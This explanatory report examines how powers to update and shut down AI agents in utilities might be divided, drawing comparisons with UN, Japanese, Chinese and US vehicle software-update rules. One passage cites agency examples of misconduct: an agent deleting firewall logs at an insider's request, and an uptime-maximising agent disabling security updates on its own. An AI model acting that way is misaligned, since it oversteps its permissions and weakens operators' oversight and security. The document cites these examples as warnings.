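# Who should control the updating and shutdown of AI agents in critical infrastructure

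## What does it mean to control the updating and shutdown of an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools or control systems, with little or no human approval of each step. Power, water and transport companies have begun to use such agents, and someone has to be able to change and stop them. For example, a water utility might buy an agent to run its pumps. Every few minutes, the agent reads reservoir levels, pipe pressures and the price of electricity, forecasts demand, and switches pumps on or off. The vendor that sold the agent built it on a model that another company trained.

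Control of an AI agent consists of several separate powers, and a different organisation may hold each one. Suppose the agent starts to let one reservoir run too low on hot afternoons. The vendor has a fix and wants to send it tonight, but the utility's engineers want to try it on a test system first. The model developer plans to retire the model version that the fix relies on, and the regulator asks whether the fire hydrants still have enough pressure.

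### Ten powers

Update authority is the power over changes to a system's software or behaviour, and it has six parts. Shutdown authority is the power to stop a system or remove its control over a process, and it has four parts.

| Power | In the pump case | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Write the fix for the low reservoir, or demand one | Vendor or model developer; the utility or regulator can ask |
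| Approve it | Decide that the fix is safe enough to use | Utility engineers, the vendor's own reviewers, or a regulator |
| Choose the time | Pick a quiet night in March over an August heatwave | Utility, or the vendor if updates arrive automatically |
| Install it | Put the new version on the running system | Whoever has the keys: vendor, integrator or utility staff |
| Refuse it | Keep the old version for good | Utility, if contract and technology allow |
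| Reverse it | Return to the version that worked | Vendor, or the utility if it kept a usable copy |
| Stop one agent | Halt the agent at one pumping station | Staff on shift |
| Cut its access to equipment | Block its commands to the pumps | The utility's control engineers, or the integrator |
| Withdraw it everywhere | Disable the product at every customer | Vendor or model developer, perhaps on a regulator's order |
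| Permit restart | Decide that the agent may run pumps again | Utility, vendor or regulator |

Contracts, law and engineering together determine who holds which powers over an agent in a given plant, and they can conflict. For example, a contract may let the utility refuse an update while the vendor's servers can install it regardless. When that happens, the party with technical access controls what happens at the time, and the contract mostly determines who pays afterwards.

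The right to delay an update is also weaker than the right to refuse it, because a utility that may postpone an update for thirty days must still take it after that. Cutting the agent's access differs from stopping it. The software keeps running and keeps its logs, which investigators will want, but its commands no longer reach the pumps. Neither step has to interrupt the water supply if older automation or staff can take over.

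### What there is to change

Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI agents in May 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. They describe a typical agent as a large language model (a model that reads and writes text) plus external tools, data sources, memory and planning routines. An "update" can touch any of these, and for the pump agent five parts matter most:

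- **Model weights.** These are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output. Normally the model developer changes them, although a vendor with its own copy can retrain that copy.
- **Instructions.** This is text that sets the agent's goals and limits. If a vendor edits "keep every reservoir above 60 per cent" to read 40, every pump behaves differently and no program code has changed.
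- **Tools and permissions.** These determine what the agent can read and what it can operate. An agent with permission only to view pump data cannot start a pump, whatever its model produces.
- **Safety filters.** These are separate checks that block certain inputs or commands. The model developer and the vendor may each run their own.
- **Surrounding code.** This is ordinary software that feeds sensor readings to the model and turns its output into commands.

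Permissions deserve more attention than they usually get. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches and has write access to almost every file. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. A better model might have refused to delete the logs, but narrower permissions would have made the deletion impossible.

In another of the agencies' examples, an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates because they force reboots. It would then be exercising the power to refuse, which nobody gave it. The agencies want agents barred from modifying their own privileges, and any sensible division of the ten powers has to start with that restriction.

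### The parties

The *model developer* trains the model. The *vendor* sells the agent, or the equipment that contains it. An *integrator* connects the product to a particular plant's pumps and controllers. The *operator*, here the utility, runs the infrastructure and is responsible for the service. The *regulator* is a public body with legal power to approve, inspect, restrict or suspend.

Real supply chains can be longer than that. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, markets a service to water utilities for building agents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products share. A utility that buys a finished agent of this kind may depend on a model developer, a cloud company, a vendor and an integrator. A single firm can fill several of these roles, which simplifies the chain but leaves fewer parties able to check one another.

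According to OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things*, 80 per cent of critical infrastructure owners and operators in the United States are in the private sector. So unless a law provides otherwise, a decision to stop an agent at a power or water company is a commercial decision as well as a safety one.

Regulators are only starting to find out which AI systems are in use. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission moved to make utilities report on their AI operations twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the uses. A duty to report gives the commission information but does not by itself transfer any of the ten powers.

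### Where the agent sits in the plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines, signals and switches. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort a site's systems into levels, from machinery at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, used the model in guidance on AI in OT that they issued with seven partner agencies in December 2025.

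| Purdue level | What is there | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, actuators | Data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Lightweight models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: Local supervision | Control-room software and operator screens for one process | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
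| 3: Site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee the whole site and store its history | Maintenance predictions; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of plant and IT data, including for threats |

The agencies say that predictive models generally work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. DC Water, Washington's water utility, fits this pattern well. The American Water Works Association's *An AI series* (2026) reports that the utility's staff use agents to find forms, track outreach and summarise long documents. If a bad update breaks one of those agents, staff have to do its task themselves.

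The pump agent does not fit within a single level. Its commands act at level 1, and its supervising software runs at level 2 or 3. If it uses a hosted model, meaning one that runs on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, the model is outside the utility's network. The developer could then alter how a pump runs by changing the model, without approval from the utility's engineers, who approve every change to their own controllers.

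### Agents that advise and agents that act

In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reported in October that most AI in American utilities supports demand forecasting and decisions about which maintenance to do first. It does not control machinery. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Utilities that cannot do this will find it harder to decide whether to reverse an update.

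The California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, uses AI agents that advise its operators. Power plants and transmission companies send it more than 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service. According to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, agents from the software company OATI now check the next day's 500-plus requests in under eight minutes each night, flag anomalies, and answer questions about procedures with citations. These are a vendor's figures, since Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI. But Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* gives a similar account of the purpose, reporting that the ISO wanted to assist its operators and chose time saved as its first measure.

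Human reviewers keep final authority over each outage, but this does not in itself give them authority over the software. OATI, the vendor, runs its applications in its own data centres, so it is in the best practical position to install a new version or withdraw the product. After a bad update, the reviewers would still make the decisions, but they would be getting worse advice and would have to notice that it was worse.

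South Korea's state water company, K-water, has gone much further, and its system is the closest real match to the pump case. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes AI control of all eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone dosing, with the technology installed at 43 plants. (*Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS 'Runway'*, by the AI company MakinaRocks, gives the number as 44.) The models are fairly conventional statistical models, not language models, and draw on one to three years of a plant's data. They produce new settings for valves, chemical doses and equipment schedules every one to five minutes. For dosing, the system sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, then applies a model suited to conditions such as heavy rain or excess algae. A separate energy system forecasts demand, works out the minimum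 pressure the reservoirs need, and schedules the combination of pumps that meets it.

Shin argues for automation because staff who rely on laboratory tests take more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background* also praises K-water's plant at Hwaseong for adjusting without manual intervention when storms muddy the water. A storm is therefore the worst time to switch the agent off, particularly if the staff are out of practice.

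In Saudi Arabia, several agents directly control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese firm that built them, trained them on a simulator of the plant using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It then introduced them in three phases and connected them to its existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. In early results, the agents cut the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) by 10 to 15 per cent, though the evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa supplies both the agents and the control system that constrains them, so one company may be able to update both.

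Both deployments go beyond the agencies' list for levels 2 and 3, where AI mostly alerts and recommends. An AI system can also move from advising to acting after purchase. In August 2024 the Korean firm SK ecoplant announced that AI which had only suggested settings to staff at its water treatment plants and incinerators would now apply them without operator intervention, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. If an agent is already connected to the controls, this step may require little more than a change of permissions. It needs somebody's explicit approval, perhaps more than any other update does.

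K-water developed its system largely for its own plants, so for now it could hold nearly all ten powers itself. That may change as other companies become involved. Shin reports that K-water has transferred 25 technologies to seven companies, and MakinaRocks is adding a generative AI layer that explains the system's recommendations to staff. Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025) describes an agreement with OpenAI that covers frameworks for autonomous plant operation.

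### One channel, every plant

Suppose 200 utilities use the same AI agent to control their pumps, and someone finds a flaw that lets an intruder send the agent commands. The vendor can fix the flaw at all 200 in one night through its update channel, meaning the servers, keys, networks and procedures it uses to change deployed systems. An intruder who steals the vendor's keys, or an engineer who mistakenly sends out a bad patch, can damage all 200 just as quickly. No one can build a channel that allows fast repairs everywhere without also making this kind of damage possible.

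CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a 2024 workshop report that network connections let infrastructure operators monitor and run equipment remotely but also gave attackers new ways in. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, think utilities are repeating with AI the pattern that began when they connected to the internet in the 1990s. They expect the stakes to be higher this time, partly because AI will displace staff and leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course.

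Letting every utility refuse updates protects well against a hijacked update channel, but it also leaves flaws unfixed for longer where staff are slow to approve patches. CSET found large differences in resources between operators, and a small-town waterworks with no software engineer is poorly equipped to judge a vendor's patch. Its right to refuse may amount to a choice between trusting the vendor and running software known to be faulty.

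Road vehicles are a useful comparison because they pose the same problem and lawmakers have already written detailed rules for it. A manufacturer can change the software in thousands of identical cars by over-the-air update. Somebody else owns the cars, a mistake can kill people who never agreed to the update, and in many countries a regulator has to approve the design before sale. UN Regulation No. 156 sets out what a manufacturer must do before it sends such an update, and authorities have had to decide who may order driverless vehicles off the road. The comparison is weaker for shutdown, because a car can usually pull over and wait, while a waterworks has to keep supplying water after its agent stops.

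## How do the UN vehicle rules divide control over software updates?

Under UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer has most of the control over a vehicle's software. The regulator audits the manufacturer's update procedures every few years and has to approve a particular update only if it affects something that a regulator has already certified. The manufacturer must be able to tell the driver about an update, but the driver has no right under the Regulation to refuse it.

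The Regulation comes under a 1958 agreement through which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The Regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the parties applying it include the European Union and Japan, according to the United Nations (2021). It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates.

### What the regulator certifies

Type approval is a certification, given before sale by a regulator called the approval authority, that a vehicle design meets the rules. A car model needs many approvals, such as one for its steering under UN Regulation No. 79 and another for its brakes. Regulation 156 adds one for how the model receives software. Before this approval is granted, the approval authority or a testing body checks on a sample vehicle that the manufacturer has built in the safeguards it described.

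The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS), the procedures by which it prepares, checks, records and delivers updates. To get the certificate, it submits documents describing the procedures, shows the authority that they meet the requirements, and signs a declaration. In the model declaration in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the manufacturer attests that the procedures "are installed and will be maintained".

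The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that this differs greatly from conventional vehicle regulation, because its staff assess a management system and interview the people involved. The agency names ISO 24089, an international standard on software update engineering, as the closest applicable standard. UN experts also refer to its 2023 edition in their non-mandatory guidance on showing compliance, according to *UN R156* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN working papers on vehicles.

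The SUMS certificate is valid for up to three years. The authority can check at any time whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and may withdraw the certificate if it does not. The manufacturer must report any change that affects the certificate, and the authority then decides whether to make new checks.

A manufacturer whose certificate has expired cannot apply for approval of a new model, but the approvals of its existing models stay valid. This protects owners, whose cars would otherwise lose their approval because of the manufacturer's paperwork. It also weakens the regulator's control over cars already sold, because the certificate rules don't require a manufacturer to stop updating those cars when its certificate expires.

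The European Union has phased the Regulation in. The Vehicle Certification Agency gives these dates for vehicles that manufacturers produce in unlimited numbers:

| Date | Vehicles that must comply |
|---|---|
| 6 July 2022 | New types, if the manufacturer sends updates that affect approved characteristics after registration |
| 7 July 2024 | All new types |
| 7 July 2026 | New complete vehicles, if the manufacturer sends updates of that kind |
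| 7 July 2029 | New completed vehicles |

A "complete" vehicle leaves its manufacturer ready for use. A "completed" vehicle is one that another company has finished, such as a van that a specialist firm has turned into an ambulance.

### One steering update, step by step

Imagine that a manufacturer learns that the power steering in one of its models gives too little help in very cold weather. Its engineers write a fix for the steering controller. Regulation 156 lists the procedures that a SUMS must contain without putting them in a strict order, but the fix would go through roughly these steps:

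1. The manufacturer identifies the cars that need the fix. It compares the update with their last known hardware and software, since some of them may have a different steering controller.
2. Engineers look for other systems that depend on the steering software. Lane-keeping assistance, for example, may send commands to the same motor.
3. The manufacturer assesses whether the fix affects any approved characteristic. It considers whether the approval file needs new entries and whether the old test results still cover the car.
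4. If the fix does affect the steering approval, the manufacturer notifies the authority that granted it. Under the usual UN procedure, the authority can accept that the car still complies or ask for a further test report, and it can refuse to extend the approval.
5. If the update leads to an extension or a new approval, the manufacturer changes the steering software's identifier, its RXSWIN.
6. The manufacturer tests the software and protects the package against tampering, normally with a digital signature.
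7. It makes information about the update available to the vehicle user and sends the package to the car.
8. The car checks that the conditions for installation hold, for example that it is parked and has enough charge, and installs the update.
9. The manufacturer records the purpose of the update, the target cars, the systems it may affect and whether it sought approval.

The RXSWIN links a vehicle's software to the vehicle's approval under a given UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* explains that the X stands for the regulation's number, so the identifier for steering is RX79SWIN. For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a register of all the relevant software versions and data such as hash values (short digital fingerprints of a file) that reveal any alteration. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port and check it against the register. This check depends on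 the manufacturer keeping the register accurate.

*Software update management systems according UNECE R156*, by the testing and certification company UL, advises manufacturers to give every software version its own identifier (RXSWIN). The Regulation requires a new identifier only when an update leads to an extension of the approval or to a new approval.

Step 3 matters most for the division of control, because the manufacturer decides whether the regulator needs to see the update. A manufacturer in a hurry has an incentive to conclude that nothing important has changed. The main safeguard is the record in step 9, which an auditor can use to challenge the decision. By then, however, the software may have been running in thousands of cars for years.

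An update to a car already on the road can raise a separate legal problem even if the regulator has approved it. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, distinguished type approval law from national or regional law on registration and operating permits. He wanted countries to harmonise their registration and permit laws so that manufacturers could send updates affecting an approval to registered cars.

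### Bug fixes and new functions

Whether an update needs the regulator's approval depends on how it affects the approved characteristics, not on its size. If the cold-weather fix only restores the steering behaviour that the original tests measured, the software version changes but the RXSWIN stays the same, and the manufacturer approves the update itself.

The manufacturer might also want to switch on automated parking in cars that already have the necessary cameras and motors. A SUMS must include a check on whether an update will "add, alter or enable" functions that were absent or inactive when the vehicle was approved. Automated parking turns the wheel in ways that the original steering tests probably did not cover, so the manufacturer would have to go to the authority. It would have to do so even if the code had been in the car since it left the factory, because switching on a dormant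 function counts as enabling it.

These categories can mislead, because a bug fix that changes how hard the motor can turn the wheel may need approval, while a new music app probably does not. The Regulation also treats a change to configuration parameters as part of a software update, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the procedure by editing a number instead of the code. Under a similar definition, the edit to the pump agent's reservoir limit would count as an update.

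### What the vehicle itself must do

The vehicle has to meet requirements of its own. Its design must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates, so that forged or corrupted packages do not get in. Further rules apply to over-the-air (OTA) updates, which arrive wirelessly and often with no mechanic nearby:

- **Power.** Installation can begin only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it, and to recover if it fails.
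- **Failure.** If installation fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state, meaning an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk.
- **Driving.** If installing an update on the move might be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle in the meantime. It must also block any function that would endanger the vehicle or the installation.
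- **Skilled work.** Some updates need a complex task to complete them, such as recalibrating a sensor. They can proceed only when someone with the right skills is present or in control of the process.
- **Notice.** Before installation, the user must be able to learn the update's purpose, the changes to the vehicle's functions, the time it will take and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, the user must be able to learn whether it worked.

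The duty to restore the old version applies only when an installation fails, not when a faulty update installs correctly. If the cold-weather fix makes the steering too light on motorways, the Regulation does not require the car to keep the old version or the manufacturer to let the owner return to it. The owner has to wait for another update, unless national recall law makes the manufacturer act sooner.

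### Can the user refuse an update?

Regulation 156 gives the user no right to refuse or delay an update. The manufacturer has to demonstrate that the user "is able to be informed" before installation, but the requirements do not mention consent. A manufacturer can choose to offer a "remind me later" button, and a contract or consumer law may give the owner more protection. A driver might also be able to delay an update by never leaving the car parked for long enough, but the manufacturer could design the system to prevent this.

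The definition of "vehicle user" further weakens the duty to inform. It covers drivers, owners, authorised technicians, and the authorised representatives or employees of a fleet manager or of the vehicle manufacturer. A manufacturer can therefore notify a bus company's head office, and the driver may hear nothing unless the company passes the message on. Read literally, the definition could let the manufacturer satisfy the requirement by informing one of its own employees. It isn't limited to vehicles still at the factory or in a workshop, though the drafters probably had those in mind.

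The Regulation gives the bus company no stronger rights than it gives a private owner. Even if the company has to run a timetable with 300 buses, the Regulation doesn't entitle it to test an update on three of them first. It would have to negotiate that right when it buys the buses.

### The 01 series makes identifiers compulsory

The original Regulation sets requirements for RXSWINs only "where a vehicle type uses" them. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes these rules, changed this in November 2025 when it adopted the 01 series of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, 42 parties voted in favour and none against. No party objected in the six months after the formal notice, so the amendments became binding on 4 June 2026 for every party that applies the Regulation, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU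 n° 156* (2026).

The 01 series makes RXSWINs mandatory. According to a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this means that a manufacturer updating registered vehicles must assign an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses in the process, except for systems for which it plans no software updates. A car could therefore carry separate identifiers for its steering, brakes and lane-keeping, and one large update might change all three.

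Manufacturers may have to change their procedures to comply. The new declarations and certificates therefore state which series of the Regulation they follow, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. An early draft from April 2024 would also have let countries phase out the first registration of vehicles without RXSWINs by 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024).

Compulsory identifiers should make it easier for regulators to find out which software a car is running. They do not give regulators more say over which updates go out, because the manufacturer is still the first to assess whether an update needs approval.

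### What regulators and industry still dispute

Type approval traditionally describes a vehicle when it goes on the market, but the vehicle's software can keep changing after that. A car sold in 2024 may get new steering software in 2027, when the factory is building the same model with a different steering motor. If the older and newer cars share an approval number, an inspector may struggle to tell which software and which version of the rules apply to each.

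According to GlobalAutoRegs, a November 2025 action plan proposes a numbering system for approval extensions that takes account of software updates. It notes that manufacturers need to show compliance at specific points in time, not only when a vehicle goes on sale. The UN's expert group on cyber security and software updates has since drafted a mandate that runs to November 2029. The mandate includes possible changes to approval numbers or a classification of updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

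In a related proposal, the experts would add rules on software identifiers to about a dozen other regulations, including those on steering and braking. Manufacturers could then apply for separate approvals for registered vehicles and new ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations*. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports that the manufacturers' association OICA doubts that this adds much and fears circular references between the regulations.

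Some basic questions were still open in September 2026, more than five years after Regulation 156 came into force. That month, Japan asked whether a manufacturer can make updates that affect an approval under regulations that do not yet refer to the identifier rules. It also asked whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval should have access to the manufacturer's register, as GlobalAutoRegs reports.

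Vehicles that several companies build in stages cause a different problem. When a specialist firm turns a van into an ambulance, it may add weight, wiring and electronics. The van's manufacturer still controls updates to the brakes, but its record of the vehicle's last known configuration may leave out the conversion. A braking update that is safe for the original van could be wrong for the ambulance. Like the integrator in the pump case, the specialist firm may understand the finished system best without controlling the updates.

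In November 2025, the trade body for trailer and body builders proposed how Regulation 156 should apply to such vehicles, and OICA presented its own paper in March 2026. Experts have made more progress on cyber security. In September 2026, the responsible UN working party adopted a clarification of which equipment Regulation 155 covers, and a final vote is due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

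Regulators and industry also disagree about which authority should be in charge. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the management system and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems for assessment and enforcement. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed requiring the same authority to do both (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155 and R156*, 2026).

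Trade bodies for manufacturers and suppliers object that a company might then need several approvals of the same management system. They would let authorities agree to rely on one another's certificates. Talks in September ended without consensus, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Germany has a good point, because an authority that has never audited a manufacturer has little basis for trusting the manufacturer's decisions about which updates need approval. But requiring the two authorities to share their findings in full might solve most of the problem at a lower cost.

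### What Regulation 155 adds

Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect their updates, but UN Regulation No. 155, on cyber security, covers attackers in much more detail. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires a manufacturer to hold a separate certificate for its cyber security management system, again for at most three years. The system must cover a vehicle type from development until the last vehicle of that type goes out of use. The manufacturer must monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. It must also deal with weaknesses "within a reasonable timeframe", but the Regulation doesn't set a number of days.

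Manufacturers must consider a long list of threats, several of which concern software updates. These include forged firmware, software altered before the update process began, stolen cryptographic keys, and staff who abuse their access to the manufacturer's servers. The list also covers attacks that disable the update server so that critical fixes cannot reach vehicles.

Regulation 155 also gives the regulator stronger sanctions. The regulator "shall" withdraw the cyber security certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements, whereas under Regulation 156 it "may" withdraw the SUMS certificate. The loss or expiry of a cyber security certificate can also lead the regulator to reopen the approvals of existing models and withdraw them. So the regulator may have more power over cars already on the road under the cyber security rules than under the software update rules.

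Suppliers have no direct role in this system. The Vehicle Certification Agency notes that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155. Manufacturers must show that they manage the risks from their suppliers and service providers. In practice, they pass requirements on to suppliers through contracts, so a supplier that serves several manufacturers may face several sets of requirements.

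The regulator benefits because it can hold one company responsible, however many others wrote the code. This works well when the manufacturer has enough bargaining power to make its suppliers cooperate. A small vendor that builds an AI agent on a large developer's model might not be able to promise the regulator as much.

### Who holds the six update powers

The table applies the six update powers from the pump example to vehicles under Regulations 155 and 156. National law and contracts can add to these rights.

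| Power | Who holds it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Manufacturer | A supplier may write the software. The authority can require the manufacturer to remedy ineffective security measures. |
| Approve it | Manufacturer; the approval authority if the update affects a type approval | The manufacturer makes the first assessment of whether it does, and auditors can check this later. |
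| Choose the time | Manufacturer | The vehicle must have enough power and be in a condition in which installation is safe. |
| Install it | Manufacturer, through its update channel or a technician | Some updates need a skilled person present or in control. |
| Refuse it | Approval authority, if the update needs its approval | The driver, owner and fleet operator have no right to refuse or delay. |
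| Reverse it | Manufacturer | The vehicle must restore the old version or enter a safe state after a failed installation, but not after a faulty update that installs correctly. |

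## How do Japan, China and the United States divide it differently?

Japan, China and the United States all let carmakers write and send software updates, but the government intervenes at different times. Japan requires a permit before a carmaker sends an update that could affect whether a car meets safety standards. China requires a filing before every update, and approval for some. In the United States, a carmaker can update a car without asking permission, and the regulator acts afterwards if it finds a safety defect.

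### Japan: a permit for risky updates

Japan applies UN Regulation 156 and also has its own law for changes to cars already on the road. A government panel pointed out that Japanese vehicle law had not anticipated companies altering cars on a large scale through a network. In its report, *自動運転等先進技術に係る制度整備小委員会報告書（概要）*, published by the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT), the panel recommended that the state check any software distribution with a large effect on safety. Parliament amended the Road Transport Vehicle Act in May 2019, and the resulting permit system began on 23 November 2020, according to MLIT's *自動車の特定改造等の許可制度を本年11月より開始します* (2020).

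The permit covers changes to the programs of automated driving and similar systems if those changes could make a car breach the safety standards. The ministry's examples of added functions are parking assistance and automatic lane changing. MLIT's *自動車の特定改造等の許可制度について* (2020) explains that a company needs a permit to send such an update over the air or to supply the software to repair shops. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the permit by having repair shops install the update.

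Whoever intends to make the change has to apply. This will normally be the manufacturer, but the duty follows the act of changing the software and not the badge on the car. The examination covers three matters:

- **Ability.** The applicant needs sound procedures for managing updates and, if it sends them over the air, for cyber security. The authorities review these procedures every three years in principle.
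- **Organisation.** The applicant must be able to correct faults that its updates cause.
- **The updated car.** The car must still meet the safety standards with the new software. The authorities check this for each permit, by vehicle type.

In Japan, one body tests vehicle software and another decides whether it may be released. The National Agency for Automotive and Land Transport Technology (NALTEC) carries out the technical examination under the *Act Partially Amending the Road Transport Vehicle Act* (Japanese Law Translation). The minister grants the permit, can order the holder to correct problems, and can revoke the permit.

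The first car sold in Japan that could drive itself while the person at the wheel stayed ready to take over could use its system only under certain conditions. According to *Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa Partners, these include a motorway with a central barrier, good weather, heavy traffic and a speed below 30 km/h. The minister sets such conditions for each automated driving system, according to *Efforts of Road Transport Bureau, MLIT For the Realization of Automated Driving* (Tada, 2020). To raise the limit to 60 km/h by update, the manufacturer would therefore need new conditions as well as a permit, and NALTEC would examine whether the car was still safe at the higher speed.

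Once the manufacturer has the permit, it can send the update. It must inform users, keep records and monitor the cars for cyber threats, much as it would under the UN rules.

MLIT's *規制の事後評価書* (2025), a review of the 2019 reforms, counts 380 permits from the start of the permit system to March 2025, or about seven a month. Under the same reforms, the ministry received only 13 applications for cars with automated driving systems, so most of the permits probably concerned ordinary driver assistance.

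A company's first application costs about ¥6.27 million (roughly US$40,000) in fees. All but ¥156,000 of this pays for two audits of its procedures. A later application that relies on the same audits should therefore cost far less, although the fees vary with the tests required.

The ministry decided to keep the system unchanged but has little evidence that it works. It had set no numerical target for the permits, and the review gives no figures for refusals, waiting times, or accidents and attacks prevented. The ministry's main evidence of success is that companies applied and officials examined the applications.

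### New functions for cars already sold

Tesla wants to update cars already owned by Japanese customers to add its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must stay attentive. Tesla was aiming for approval by the end of 2026, and one update could then activate the system in about 40,000 cars, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Begins FSD Testing in Tokyo Ahead of 2026 Japan Launch*.

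The ministry has accepted the principle that manufacturers may add such functions by update, according to Teslarati's *Japan paves the way for Tesla Full Self-Driving domestic rollout*, which relies on a report in the newspaper Nikkei. This does not amount to approving Tesla's system. The ministry had just confirmed the permit rule in its 2025 review, so such an update presumably still needs a permit.

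In 2026 the ministry postponed, from 1 September to 1 November, the date from which models already in production must be built to receive updates safely. It did so because an earthquake in Kumamoto had delayed cars that customers had already ordered, according to MLIT's *熊本地震を踏まえた自動車の安全・環境基準の適用延期* (2026). In February, Japan began to accept certain American-made cars without further tests if they had passed US procedures, according to MLex's *Japan creates fast-track approval for US-made cars under tariff pact* (2026). That scheme covers sales rather than updates, but it could leave Japanese officials examining an update to a car whose original software they had never tested.

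### China: a filing for every update

In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approves vehicles for sale and receives filings about updates, while the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) supervises recalls. MIIT set up its filing system in April 2022. In February 2025 the two regulators issued a joint notice that tightened control over vehicle approvals, recalls and over-the-air updates.

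A manufacturer first files information about its own ability to manage updates and about the vehicle models concerned. It then files each update before sending it. What else it must do depends on what the update changes:

| Effect of the update | What the manufacturer must do first |
|---|---|
| No change to safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection | File it with MIIT |
| A change in any of these | File it with evidence that the car still meets the rules |
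| A change to technical parameters in the vehicle's approval | Have MIIT amend the approval |
| A change to automated driving that doesn't need constant human supervision | Obtain MIIT's approval |
| Repair of a safety defect | File a recall plan with SAMR |

For a new music app, the manufacturer files the update with MIIT and goes ahead. MIIT learns about the app but does not vouch for it. The filing still lets an investigator who later looks into a series of crashes see what the manufacturer changed and when. American and Japanese officials have no equivalent list of every update.

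The recall rule is meant to stop manufacturers from quietly repairing defects through updates. A manufacturer that discovers its cars sometimes brake late could put the repair into a routine update and describe it as "improved driving comfort". Owners would never learn that their cars had been dangerous, and the regulator would not find out how many were affected. In November 2020 SAMR ruled this out, at least on paper, by telling manufacturers that an update that repairs a defect is a recall and needs a recall plan. If the update fails to fix the defect or creates another one, the manufacturer has to recall the cars again. In August 2025 the two regulators published a further draft notice that would bar manufacturers from using updates to conceal defects or evade responsibility.

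Such a ban is hard to enforce because the manufacturer usually knows about the defect first, but SAMR can compare the filings with complaints and crash reports. In March 2025, three people died when an SU7, made by Xiaomi, crashed shortly after using driver assistance. Almost six months later, in September, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s to correct their motorway driver assistance by over-the-air update, so prior filing had not prevented the problem.

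China also has a mandatory standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to already approved types from January 2028. Much of it resembles Regulation 156, but it divides control differently by requiring the user to confirm an over-the-air update before the car installs it. It also requires that people inside can unlock the doors during installation.

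Chinese drivers can therefore delay an update in practice, a power the UN rules do not give them. The disadvantage is that the defect stays in the car for as long as the driver postpones the update.

### The United States: update first, answer for it later

American law has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests a sample afterwards. No federal standard governs how a manufacturer prepares or delivers updates. A manufacturer may not knowingly disable equipment that a safety standard requires, but nobody checks in advance whether an update does this.

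In October 2020, Tesla sent some drivers a trial version of its self-driving software that could roll through certain stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, although American traffic law requires a full stop. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed in January 2022 to recall 53,822 cars and switched the function off by update. The software had been available for 15 months by then, whereas in Japan an examiner would have had a chance to object before any car received it.

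NHTSA's main power comes from recall law. A manufacturer that determines its cars have a safety defect must report it within five working days. It must then notify owners, normally within 60 days, and repair the cars free of charge. The repair can be an over-the-air update, which doesn't require owners to take their cars in.

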